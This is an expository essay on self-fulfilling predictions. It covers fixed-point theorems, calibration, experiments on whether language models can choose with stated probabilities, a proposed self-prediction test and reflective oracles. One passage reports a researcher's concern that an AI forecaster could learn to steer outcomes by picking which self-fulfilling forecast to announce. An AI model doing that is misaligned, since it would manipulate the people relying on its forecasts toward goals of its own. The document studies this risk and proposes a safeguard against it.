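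According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the 1954 theorem has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics, but a more lasting objection is to its assumption that people's reactions are continuous. Some writers, including Henshel (1995), think this assumption conflicts with what we know about societies, so the theorem rarely applies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

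A forecaster may be unable to find an accurate forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function R, including how much people will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different R and a different accurate forecast.

An agent that predicts itself has the same problem, because its prediction must account for how much weight it will give to its own report. In the earlier example, the question alone gave A a probability of 0.55, and the report then shifted it. If the model gave its report half as much weight, the response map would be f(p) = 0.375 + 0.25p, and the fixed point would be 0.5 instead of 0.4. A model that misestimated this weight would report the wrong number even if it predicted everything else about the choice correctly.

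### Reports with a limited number of digits

A language model writes its report in digits, so it has only finitely many reports of a given length, and the fixed point may not be among them. If the probability of A is 1/3 whatever the model reports, then "0.33" is slightly too low and "0.34" is too high. We also learn little from continuity here, because there is no report between 0.33 and 0.34 at which to check for a jump. We need to know how much f can change from one report to the next.

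The Lipschitz constant L measures this. It is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two reports, so that |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q| for every p and q. Suppose the possible reports run from 0 to 1 in steps of d. Plot f for each of them and join neighboring points with straight lines. The result is a continuous map with the same L, so it has a fixed point p*. Some report r lies within d/2 of p*, and its error is

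|f(r) − r| ≤ |f(r) − f(p*)| + |p* − r| ≤ Ld/2 + d/2 = (1 + L)d/2.

In the worked example, L is 0.5. If the model reports whole percentages, d is 0.01 and some report has an error of at most 0.0075. If it reports only tenths, the bound is 0.075. The same reasoning applies to vote counts, so it partly answers Barrow. The theorem may not give an exactly correct forecast of a discrete quantity, but it gives a nearly correct one if the response is gradual.

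Reporting more digits doesn't make the threshold agent's best report more accurate. When it reports in tenths, its probability of choosing A falls from 1 to 0 between 0.4 and 0.5, so L is 10 and the bound is 0.55. When it reports whole percentages, L is 100 and the bound is 0.505. L grows in proportion as the steps shrink, and the best report is still wrong by 0.5.

A model might also choose differently after reading "0.5", "50%" or "an even chance", even though all three express the same probability, so the response map is well defined only for a fixed format. Within that format, a model might treat a round figure such as 50 percent as an admission of ignorance and 49 percent as a considered estimate, which would make L large near 50 percent.

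### Why matching averages is not enough

As in the earlier example of a model that reported either 0.2 or 0.6, the average report can match how often A comes up even though every report is wrong. A can even be less likely after a higher report. For example, if a model reports 0.3 and 0.5 equally often, with f(0.3) = 0.5 and f(0.5) = 0.3, the average report and the overall chance of A are both 0.4. Anyone who used these reports to tell which runs were more likely to end in A would do worse than by guessing.

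Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, defines a range of standards that includes both matching averages and full consistency. In a simplified form, let y be 1 if the agent picks A and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be a function of the report p. A forecaster passes the test c if the average of

c(p)(y − p)

is close to zero. If c always equals 1, the test only compares the average report with the overall frequency of A, and the model above passes. Now let c equal 1 for reports of 0.3 and 0 for all others. The average is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1, so the model fails. A forecaster who passes all such tests exactly is calibrated, which means that A follows each report as often as the report predicts. For a self-prediction, this requires every report that the agent actually gives to be a fixed point.

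Perdomo proves that a forecaster can do well on many tests at once even when the response map has jumps. The method runs a forecasting algorithm for n rounds, updating the forecasting rule as outcomes arrive, and then picks one of the n resulting rules at random for each new prediction. The errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The algorithms Perdomo uses require tests that are continuous in the report, so the tests can't separate two reports that are almost equal.

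Suppose the threshold agent reports 0.49 half the time and 0.50 the other half. It always picks A after reporting 0.49 and never after reporting 0.50. Someone who rounds the reports to one decimal place sees a prediction of 0.5 every time and finds that the agent picks A on half of the runs. The randomized forecasts may therefore satisfy an observer who only needs a rough long-run rate, but taken at face value they are useless for predicting any single choice.

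### When there is only one fixed point

Banach's theorem of 1922 guarantees exactly one fixed point if L is below one, a condition that Oesterheld and colleagues also use for performative forecasts. There can't be two, because if p and q were both fixed points, then

|p − q| = |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q|,

which is impossible for L below one unless p and q are equal. The theorem applies when changing the report always changes the probability by less. It doesn't matter whether the agent tends to follow its reports or to resist them.

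An agent can also have a single fixed point when L is one or more. For f(p) = 1 − p, L equals one and the only fixed point is 1/2. Any continuous map that never rises has exactly one fixed point, because f(p) − p then falls as p increases and can equal zero only once. If an agent has several fixed points, the average slope of f between any two of them is exactly one, so the map must rise at least as fast as the report somewhere.

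Palacio-Vera similarly distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits, and depositors who withdraw their money because they expect others to are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, expectations can be self-fulfilling, and a public prediction can be correct even where a private one can't be.

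In the extreme case, an agent treats its report as a plan and carries it out perfectly. Its response map is f(p) = p, so every report is a fixed point. Any report it makes is therefore accurate, and requiring consistency does not narrow down which one it should make.

### What happens when the prediction is repeated

Suppose an agent reports p, someone measures how often it then picks A, and the agent gives that frequency as its next report. Each round replaces p with f(p). A model could do something similar in its own reasoning by making an estimate, considering how that would affect its choice, and revising the estimate.

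A forecaster can reach a fixed point in this way without trying to. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical forecasting machine whose operators keep asking it the same question. Each time, the machine accounts for its latest published answer and people's likely reaction to it. The answers keep changing until one repeats, and that answer is a fixed point. The machine needs only data about its previous forecast, not a concept of itself.

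The process may not converge, but an accurate forecast can exist even if it doesn't. The philosopher Roger Buck argued that correct public prediction is possible provided the sequence of corrected forecasts converges. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood their theorem. A forecaster who knows the response map can solve f(p) = p in advance and publish only the solution.

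Whether repeated prediction converges depends on the slope of f at the fixed point. If the slope at p* is s and the current report is off by a small amount e, the next report is off by about s × e. If s is between −1 and 1, the error shrinks and the fixed point is stable. If s is above 1 or below −1, the error grows. A negative slope makes the reports alternate between too high and too low. In the worked example the slope is 0.5 everywhere, so the distance from the fixed point, 0.4, halves each round. A first report of 0.6 leads to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.425.

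If L is below one, Banach's theorem guarantees that repetition converges from any starting point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the same theorem to show when repeatedly retraining a model on data it influences converges.

The slope of the bank-run map from earlier, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), is

1 − 1.5[(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)].

At each fixed point, two of the three products in the brackets are zero. The slopes are 1 − 1.5(0.4) = 0.4 at 0.1, 1 − 1.5(−0.15) = 1.225 at 0.6, and 1 − 1.5(0.24) = 0.64 at 0.9. The outer fixed points are stable because their slopes are below 1, and the middle one is unstable because its slope is above 1. Forecasts below 0.6 move toward 0.1, and those above 0.6 move toward 0.9.

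| Round | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.263 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.858 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |

The two starting forecasts differ by only 0.2, but they lead to very different outcomes for the bank. The forecast of 0.6 is as accurate as the other two, but repeated forecasting will almost never reach it, because even a tiny error in either direction grows by more than a fifth each round.

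Noise makes the result less predictable near 0.6. Suppose a language model had this response map and an experimenter estimated each value from 120 runs. After a report of 0.55, the true probability is about 0.54, but the estimate would exceed 0.6 slightly less than 10% of the time, and the next report would then move toward 0.9 instead of 0.1.

Rounding can stop the drift. If the newspaper prints only tenths, a forecast of 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.476, which rounds back to 0.5. The forecast then repeats forever although it is not a fixed point. The same happens at 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. All five forecasts are within 0.045 of the probabilities they lead to, so they are correct to the nearest tenth. But getting the same rounded forecast twice does not show that it is exactly self-consistent.

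### Cycles, and how averaging stops them

With f(p) = 1 − p, the slope is −1 and repeated prediction never settles unless it starts at 1/2. A report of 0.3 leads to 0.7, which leads back to 0.3. The rock-paper-scissors agent repeats a cycle of three predictions, in which its reported probability of rock goes from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.3 and back to 0.5.

Both cycles stop if the agent's next report is the average of its last report and the probability that report produced. For f(p) = 1 − p, this average is always 1/2, so the agent reaches the fixed point after one round from any start. The rock-paper-scissors agent takes longer, and each round halves its distance from playing every move with probability one third.

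More generally, the next report can be

(1 − w)p + w f(p),

where w is the weight on the new probability. This rule has exactly the same fixed points as f, but the slope at each of them changes from s to 1 − w(1 − s). With w = 1/2, a slope of −1 becomes 0 and a slope of −2 becomes −0.5. If s is below 1, a small enough w always makes the fixed point stable. If s is above 1, no positive w does. Averaging therefore helps an agent that resists its own predictions, but it can't bring the bank-run forecast to 0.6, where a slope of 1.225 becomes 1.1125.

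Temperature can determine whether repeated prediction converges or cycles. In the example with log-odds of 4(1/2 − p), the slope at the fixed point is −1/T. At a temperature of 2, the slope is −0.5 and repeated prediction converges to 1/2. At a temperature of 0.5, the slope is −2 and the reports end up alternating between about 0.02 and 0.98. The fixed point is 1/2 in both cases, so an accurate report exists even when the reports cycle.

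Averaging can't create a fixed point where none exists. Suppose the threshold agent first reports 0.3, and each later report is the average of 0.3 and all the probabilities of picking A that its earlier reports produced. Its first six reports are 0.3, 0.65, 0.43, 0.58, 0.46 and 0.55, and later reports approach 1/2. The agent picks A after about half of its reports. But it always picks A after a report below 1/2 and never after one above 1/2, so each report is still wrong by about 0.5 or more.

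Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, study a similar process in games with several players. In each round, a fixed algorithm publishes a prediction of how everyone will play, and each player chooses the best action given that prediction. The algorithm is only weakly calibrated, a looser standard that barely distinguishes between very similar forecasts. Its predictions are still often close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. As with the threshold agent, a prediction near the equilibrium may be far from what the players do in that round.

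### Which fixed point is desirable

A forecaster can't use consistency to choose between several fixed points, even though a bank run is nine times as likely after a forecast of 0.9 as after one of 0.1. Repeated prediction settles on one fixed point, but which one depends on the first guess. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as an advantage for AI forecasters, because a system whose choice of fixed point depends on an accident isn't steering the world toward a goal of its own. The accident can still be bad for depositors, for example if a first guess of 0.7 leads to the forecast of 0.9.

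An agent can also get stuck with a self-prediction that is accurate but leads to a bad outcome. Suppose the driver who passes identical exits predicts that they will always leave. They must then be at the first exit, since they would never have driven past it. Leaving there gives a payoff of zero, and so does continuing, because they would leave at the second exit, where the payoff is also zero. Since neither choice is better, the prediction is consistent. Continuing with probability 20/27 is also a consistent prediction, and its expected payoff is much higher.

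Consistency also doesn't make a prediction informative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) observes that most response maps have fixed points, but that a fixed-point prediction can still score arbitrarily badly. Perdomo proves that a perfectly calibrated forecast can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest average squared error of any available forecast. For example, if the agent with f(p) = p reports 1/2, its choice becomes a coin toss and the average squared error is 0.25. If it reports 0 or 1, the error is zero. All three reports are consistent, but the lower error doesn't make 0 or 1 a better choice, because an agent may have good reasons to randomize.

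When there are several fixed points, a forecaster can influence the outcome through the rule it uses to choose among them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, worries that an AI forecaster could learn to do this. He proposes that it report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The response map then acts on sets, and a larger set of reports leads to a larger set of outcomes. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, such a map has a smallest fixed point. The forecaster must report that one, which removes its choice among fixed points.

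For simple questions about a probability, and under a mild assumption that the response is monotonic, Heitzig shows that the answer is an interval from the probability without any forecast to the fixed point that repeated prediction would reach from there. In the worked example, where the model picks A with probability 0.6 when nobody asks, the interval would be 0.4 to 0.6. In the bank example, if the chance of a run without a forecast were 0.5, the interval would be 0.1 to 0.5, and if that chance were 0.7, it would be 0.7 to 0.9. The forecaster can no longer choose which equilibrium to announce, but the reader gets a vaguer answer, and a bank that starts in a weak position still gets an alarming forecast.

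## How language models choose when they are told a probability

The predictions a language model can make consistently depend on the shape of its response map, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of such a map. In the closest experiments, researchers state a probability in the prompt, tell the model to choose with that probability, and count how often it picks each option.

The instruction "Choose J with probability 0.25" tells a model what to do, while the prediction "I will choose J with probability 0.25" describes what it expects to do. A model might follow the instruction but ignore the prediction. Responses to the instruction still show how a model behaves when it treats a number in its context as a plan. If a model can't choose J a quarter of the time when told to, it is unlikely to do so just because it predicted it would, unless it would have chosen J about that often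 anyway.

### Foster's test of stated probabilities

Foster told six models to choose between two letters, picking a named letter with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π. There were no prizes and no opponent. Three of the models have public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Foster used nine values of π from 1/100 to 99/100, and in the main test the models made every decision in a new conversation.

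Models often favor particular letters or positions. To balance these preferences, Foster used three pairs of letters and varied which letter the prompt named and which it listed first, making 12 versions of each prompt. Each open model gave 480 replies per probability, and each commercial model gave 120.

If we treat the stated probability as a report p, the share of replies that chose the named letter estimates f(p). The table gives four such maps, in percent, at a temperature of one.

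| Stated probability | Qwen3.8, immediate answers | Nemotron 3.5, immediate answers | Gemma 4, after reasoning | Gemma 4, reasoning with a random-number tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 56 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 65 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 | 21 | 69 | 0 | 24 |
| 33 | 31 | 71 | 0 | 31 |
| 50 | 66 | 81 | 70 | 49 |
| 67 | 89 | 89 | 100 | 66 |
| 75 | 89 | 89 | 100 | 74 |
| 90 | 89 | 90 | 100 | 89 |
| 99 | 97 | 89 | 100 | 99 |

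When Gemma 4 had to answer immediately, it chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 replies to prompts that gave the letters unequal probabilities, at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Nemotron tended to choose the letter named in the prompt, whatever its probability, and chose it in 56 percent of replies when told to do so 1 percent of the time. Qwen3.8 followed the instruction most closely, with an average error of 9.1 percentage points.

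Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. After reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies where the probabilities were unequal, and Qwen3.8's average error doubled to 18.4 points. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 46 times after reasoning and 1,450 times when it answered immediately. Foster ran the commercial models only with reasoning. Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies.

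Foster also searched the reasoning for certain phrases. About 88 percent of Nemotron's replies and 68 percent of Qwen3.8's included a phrase meaning that the model could not randomize. Gemma 4 used wording that suggests an imagined draw, such as a die landing on a number, in 64.5 percent of its replies. Yet it never chose the less likely letter, so either the imagined draws always produced the more likely one or Gemma 4 did not follow them.

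A higher temperature reduced error only where a model was not already certain. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 cut the average error of Qwen3.8's immediate answers from 17.6 to 9.1 points, but Gemma 4's error changed by less than one point across the whole temperature range.

### Which predictions would stay accurate

If we make the large assumption that a model would respond to its own reports as these models responded to the instruction, we can work out which reports would be consistent.

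For Gemma 4, almost the only accurate predictions would be near-certain ones. A report of 1 percent leads to a probability of about zero, so it is wrong by one point, while a report of 25 percent is wrong by 25 points. The threshold agent's map jumps down at 1/2 and has no fixed point. Gemma 4's map jumps up instead, so reports of 0 and 1 would be fixed points if the pattern extends to them. If the map is continuous, it must also have a fixed point between 1/3 and 1/2, where f rises from 0 to 0.70. That fixed point would be unstable, and repeated prediction would move away from it toward 0 or 1.

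Tests at more closely spaced probabilities put the jump very close to 1/2. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, with 100 calls for each value of p. In all eight, the share of 1s jumped at p = 0.5, and a request for 49 percent produced almost no 1s. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature of 2 had almost no effect. A one-point difference in the stated probability also outweighed the models' bias toward certain words. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" far more often than "moon" at even odds, but never chose "sun" when the prompt gave it 49 percent.

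Qwen3.8's immediate answers would allow more varied predictions. If we join its points in the table with straight lines, the map crosses the diagonal near 0.15, 0.36 and 0.89. These positions are uncertain because some gaps between f(p) and p are within sampling error. As in the bank-run example, the outer fixed points are stable and the middle one is not. A first report of 0.5 would lead to 0.66 and then to about 0.88, while reports starting at 0.3 would fall toward 0.15.

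### How averages hide order effects

Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the named letter in 51 percent of replies when told to choose it half the time. That share was 35 percent when the prompt listed the named letter first and 67 percent when it came second. A prediction of 50 percent would therefore be off by about 1 point overall, but by at least 15 points for either order.

The order of the letters can also move a fixed point. Nemotron's map in the table crosses the diagonal at about 0.90, but the crossing was near 0.81 when the prompt listed the named letter first and near 0.99 when it listed that letter second. A report of 90 percent therefore matches Nemotron's choices averaged over the prompts, but not its choices under either order alone.

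In one game, Foster sometimes set the prizes so that the models had no reason to prefer either action. In one of the two roles, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies it gave after reasoning. Each action was listed first in half the prompts, so each was chosen exactly 50 percent of the time, even though the model always made the same choice when given the same prompt.

Balancing the prompts is the right way to isolate the effect of the stated probability. But a model predicting its own choice sees only one version of the prompt, so we need a separate map for each version.

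### Earlier choices in the context

In another treatment, Foster had the models make ten decisions in a row with a record of their earlier choices. At even odds, the record brought five of the six models to between 49 and 55 percent, but they achieved this by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas only about a quarter would if the choices were independent coin tosses.

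When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 tended to match the stated proportions within each sequence. Told to choose a letter with probability 1/3, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would do so in about 12 of the 48. Nemotron and the commercial models still chose the likelier letter almost every time.

Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections when they asked for two answers in one reply. At a requested 49 percent, the first answer was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1".

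A prediction of 50 percent can therefore match the overall frequency in a sequence of choices and still be badly wrong for each choice in it. The measured map also depends on how many choices the model has already made, so a fixed point for the first choice may not be one for the second.

### A random-number tool

Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. They could decide whether to call it and how to use the result. In the stated-probability task, they called it for almost every decision. Their rule was nearly always to choose the named letter if the number was below π. In the remaining calls they used an equivalent rule, such as choosing the letter if the number was at least 1 − π.

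| Model | Average error without the tool | Average error with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Errors are in percentage points. Even a player who followed every probability exactly would show an average error of about 2.5 points with 120 replies per probability, or 1.3 with 480, so the models with the tool were about as accurate as the test could detect.

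With the tool, the map is close to f(p) = p, as it was for the earlier agent that carries out its report as a plan. If a model treated its own report as a target in the same way, every prediction would be roughly consistent, so consistency would no longer determine which one to make.

But a prediction doesn't tell the model to randomize, and without that instruction the model may not use the tool. Foster's game shows this. It is a version of matching pennies between Row, who wants to match, and Column. Row's prize when it plays Top and Column plays Left is k times a base amount. In equilibrium, Column plays Left with probability 1/k, and Row plays Top half the time for every k because Column's prizes stay the same. The prompt doesn't state either probability.

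Without the tool, all six models chose Top in at least 95 percent of replies when they played as Row and k was 8, about as often as people did in an earlier experiment. With the tool, Haiku drew a number in 2,139 of 2,160 decisions, and its average distance from equilibrium fell from 17.3 to 2.2 points. Gemma 4 drew in 98 percent of decisions when k was 2 but in only 7 percent when k was 4 or 8, and its average distance rose slightly, from 18.5 to 19.1 points. An opponent who had learned the models' habits could still have earned about 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models.

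### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model can describe a probability correctly and still fail to follow it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it chose B in all 200. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.7 and 0.3.

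Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 when the model drew one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution. Error is measured as total variation distance, which for two options is the gap between the actual and intended probability of A. Seven changes to the sampling prompt, including examples and step-by-step reasoning, left the average error between 0.43 and 0.52.

Telling the model to choose A 70 percent of the time made it even more likely to choose A. Without the instruction, the log-odds of A over B were 6.5, so the model already chose A almost every time. With the instruction, they rose to 14.75. Lowering the probability of A to 70 percent would then take a temperature of about 17, and the provider's maximum is 2.

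Having the model make up a random number didn't help. In one version, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write down a number between 0 and 1 and choose A if it was below 0.7. The model followed the rule perfectly, but all of its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose A every time. Its ability to follow the rule also explains why an external random number works so well.

Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to make the problem worse. In three model families, average errors rose from about 0.2 before this training to between 0.34 and 0.54 after it. In a fourth, OLMo-2, they rose at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further training on code, without instructions, did not raise errors. The step in the response map may therefore result largely from instruction tuning.

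*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models had to reproduce human behavior. Models gave individual answers to economic games and personality surveys, and also stated the whole distribution of human answers. Most general-purpose models did better at stating the distribution. For opening moves in the games, on a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5's simulated answers were an average distance of 26.7 from the human distribution, while its description was 8.9 away. The distance measures how far the model's answers would have to move to match the human ones. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, showed the opposite pattern, with distances of 16.9 for simulation and 32.3 for description.

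None of these descriptions is a self-prediction. GPT-4o restated the probabilities in its instructions, and the models in BehaviorBench described people. If GPT-4o had been predicting its own choices, the accurate answer would have been 1 for A and 0 for B, so its answer of 0.7 and 0.3 would have been off by 30 percentage points.

### Probabilities about the model's own choice

A few experiments come closer to self-prediction. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o how often it had given each answer over 200 runs, said that this was far from the target, and asked it to produce the target. The error fell from 0.475 to 0.305 for a fair coin, but the model still picked A every time for the 70/30 choice. The reported frequencies may have contributed little to the coin result, because the error fell to 0.295 when the user merely apologized for unclear instructions and restated the target. Unlike a forecast,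 which describes what the model will do, the feedback also came with a request to behave differently.

Models also write probabilities for themselves while reasoning. Yang and Zhang gave five models a fragment of genetic data that matched genes A and B equally well, and asked them to assign it so that the final totals mirrored the true activity of the genes. Of the earlier fragments, 1,000 had gone to A and 1,500 to B, so the best policy was to choose A 40 percent of the time. All five models worked this out but almost never chose A.

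Foster found the same pattern in a sample of replies from the matching-pennies game. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model computed the equilibrium probabilities, then gave reasons for choosing a single action. In one reply, the model wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

In these cases, the model had written the probability itself, and it was in the model's context when it chose. But the probability described the best policy, and may not have been a prediction of what the model would do. So writing down a probability is not enough to make a model choose with that probability. We can't tell from these cases whether a sincere prediction would have any effect.

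### A direct test

The self-prediction tests described earlier keep the forecast away from the choice. So does *Looking Inward* (2024), which also removes chance by measuring the choice at a temperature of zero. A test of the response map would have to put the forecast and the choice together:

1. Find choices that have no correct answer and on which the model varies. Measure P(A | c) for each in new conversations.
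2. Ask the model how likely it is to choose A in its next reply. Repeat this many times and record the reports.
3. Begin new conversations with the same choice and question, and write a report into the model's turn. Use every value from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five.
4. Let the model choose many times after each report, and plot f.
5. Compare the reports from step 2 with the curve.

The wording of the question matters. Zeng and colleagues asked how often a feature would appear if the model wrote its code "multiple times with resampling", which refers to new attempts. Here the question should refer to the model's next choice in the same conversation.

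With 21 reports and 480 choices after each, testing one version of one prompt would take 10,080 choices. This test could detect a difference of about six percentage points between the choice rates after any two reports. Open models could greatly reduce the computation needed. Armstrong measured the effect of a planted Yes or No from the probabilities that the model computed for its next answer. If the choice is a single letter and the model answers immediately, an experimenter could read f(p) the same way, without sampling.

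The number could influence the choice for reasons unrelated to prediction, so the test needs controls. Blanking out the report would separate the effect of the question from that of the answer. Other versions could attribute the same number to another model or present it as an instruction. If these versions gave the same curve as the original, the model would be responding to the number and not to its being a self-prediction. The experimenter should also compare the planted reports with natural ones where there are enough of them.

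Suppose the test produced the map from the earlier worked example, where P(A | c) is 0.6 and the fixed point is 0.4. Reports near 0.6 would suggest that the model was predicting what it would do in a new conversation. Reports near 0.4 would suggest that it had allowed for the effect of its own answer. It could also give such reports by chance, so the test should cover many choices with different fixed points. If the map were flat, allowing for the effect of the answer would not change the report. If the map were close to f(p) = p, every report would be accurate, so the test could not measure foresight.

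The experimenter should run the test with and without reasoning, and with and without a random-number tool. A model that reasons after the planted report may write a new prediction before it chooses. The experimenter should record that prediction too, since the choice may depend more on it than on the planted one.

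## Oracles that answer questions about the programs consulting them

The threshold agent described earlier picks A exactly when it reports a probability of A below 1/2, so no probability it reports can be accurate. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a device that can still answer questions about such an agent consistently. It answers only yes or no, and it may answer at random when the agent's probability of picking A equals the threshold in the question.

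In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult during a calculation. It has little in common with an oracle AI. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an oracle for programs that predict one another. Suppose two deterministic programs play matching pennies and each has the other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its move, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes. They also can't both predict correctly by another method, because the loser would have foreseen the loss and shown the other side of its coin. A halting oracle doesn't help, because in general it can't predict programs that consult it.

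### What the oracle answers

The programs in this theory can toss coins with any rational probability and can consult the oracle. A query consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes with certainty.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no with certainty.
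- If the probability equals p, it may answer yes with any probability.

M may itself consult the oracle, including with queries about M. The oracle makes a fresh random draw for each query, so a table giving the probability of a yes for every query describes it completely. An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every program that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1.

A program can use such an oracle to estimate a probability by repeated halving. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle answers no at 1/2, yes at 1/4, no at 3/8 and no at 5/16, which places the probability between 0.25 and 0.3125. Ten queries narrow the range to less than 0.001, but no number of queries can establish that the probability is exactly 0.3. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the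 random answers at equality hide the exact value and so prevent a contradiction. The contradiction would arise if a program could determine its own exact probability and apply the threshold agent's rule to it.

### A program that does the opposite

Let M query the oracle about itself with threshold p, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. (Programmers have a standard technique for giving a program access to its own code.) If x is the probability that the oracle answers yes, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. There are three cases:

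- If 1 − x were above p, the oracle would have to answer yes with certainty. Then x would be 1 and M would never output 1, so its probability of doing so could not be above p.
- If 1 − x were below p, the oracle would have to answer no with certainty. Then x would be 0 and M would always output 1, so its probability of doing so could not be below p.
- If 1 − x equals p, the oracle may answer at random, and x = 1 − p is consistent.

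M therefore outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and every reflective oracle must answer yes with probability 1 − p. When p is 0.5, the case that Fallenstein and colleagues work through, the oracle is equally likely to answer yes or no. When p is 0.3, the oracle answers yes in 70 percent of runs, and M outputs 1 in the other 30 percent.

This is another case in which the averages match but the individual predictions fail. The oracle is consistent about M's overall probability of outputting 1, but M always outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The oracle's answer concerns the probability, before that answer is drawn, that M outputs 1, whereas a same-context self-prediction has to be accurate after each report.

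### Why a reflective oracle exists

Allowing the threshold agent to randomize at the cutoff restored a fixed point, by Kakutani's theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to all programs at once.

1. **The space.** A candidate solution consists of two infinite tables. One gives the probability of a yes for every query. The other gives, for every program, a number that is meant to be its probability of outputting 1. A half-finished run counts as a program of its own. All entries lie between 0 and 1, so the average of any two candidates is another candidate, and the space is convex. It is also compact, although it has infinitely many dimensions.
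2. **The map.** For each candidate, a set-valued map f gives the revised candidates that are permitted. If the second table gives M a number above p, the revised probability of a yes to the query about M and p is 1. If the number is below p, it is 0, and if the number equals p, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The revised number for M comes from looking one step ahead. It is 1 if M stops with output 1 and 0 if M stops with output 0. If M consults the oracle and the first table gives a yes probability q, the revised number is q times the number for the run that continues after a yes, plus 1 − q times the number for the run that continues after a no. Coin tosses work in the same way.
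3. **Convexity.** Each revised entry is either a single number or free to take any value from 0 to 1. The set of permitted revisions is therefore never empty, and it is always closed and convex.
4. **Closed graph.** Suppose a sequence of candidates approaches a limit, and a permitted revision of each approaches a limit too. The second limit must be a permitted revision of the first. The one-step formulas are continuous, so they cause no difficulty. If the limiting number for M is above p, then from some point on the numbers in the sequence are also above p, so the revised probability of a yes is 1 from there on and in the limit. The same argument works below p, and at p every value is permitted.
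5. **The fixed point.** Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to spaces like this one in 1952. The extended theorem guarantees a candidate that is one of its own permitted revisions.

The last step is to check that the second table contains the true probabilities. Induction on the number of steps T shows that the entry for M is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. If M is certain to stop with one of these outputs, the two bounds converge to the same value as T grows, so the entry is M's actual probability of outputting 1. The first table then follows the oracle's rules.

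For the inverting program, we can leave out the intermediate steps and keep two entries, the probability x of a yes and the number e for M. The revised e is 1 − x. The revised x is 1 if e is above p, 0 if e is below p, and any value from 0 to 1 if they are equal. Only the pair e = p and x = 1 − p can stay the same after revision.

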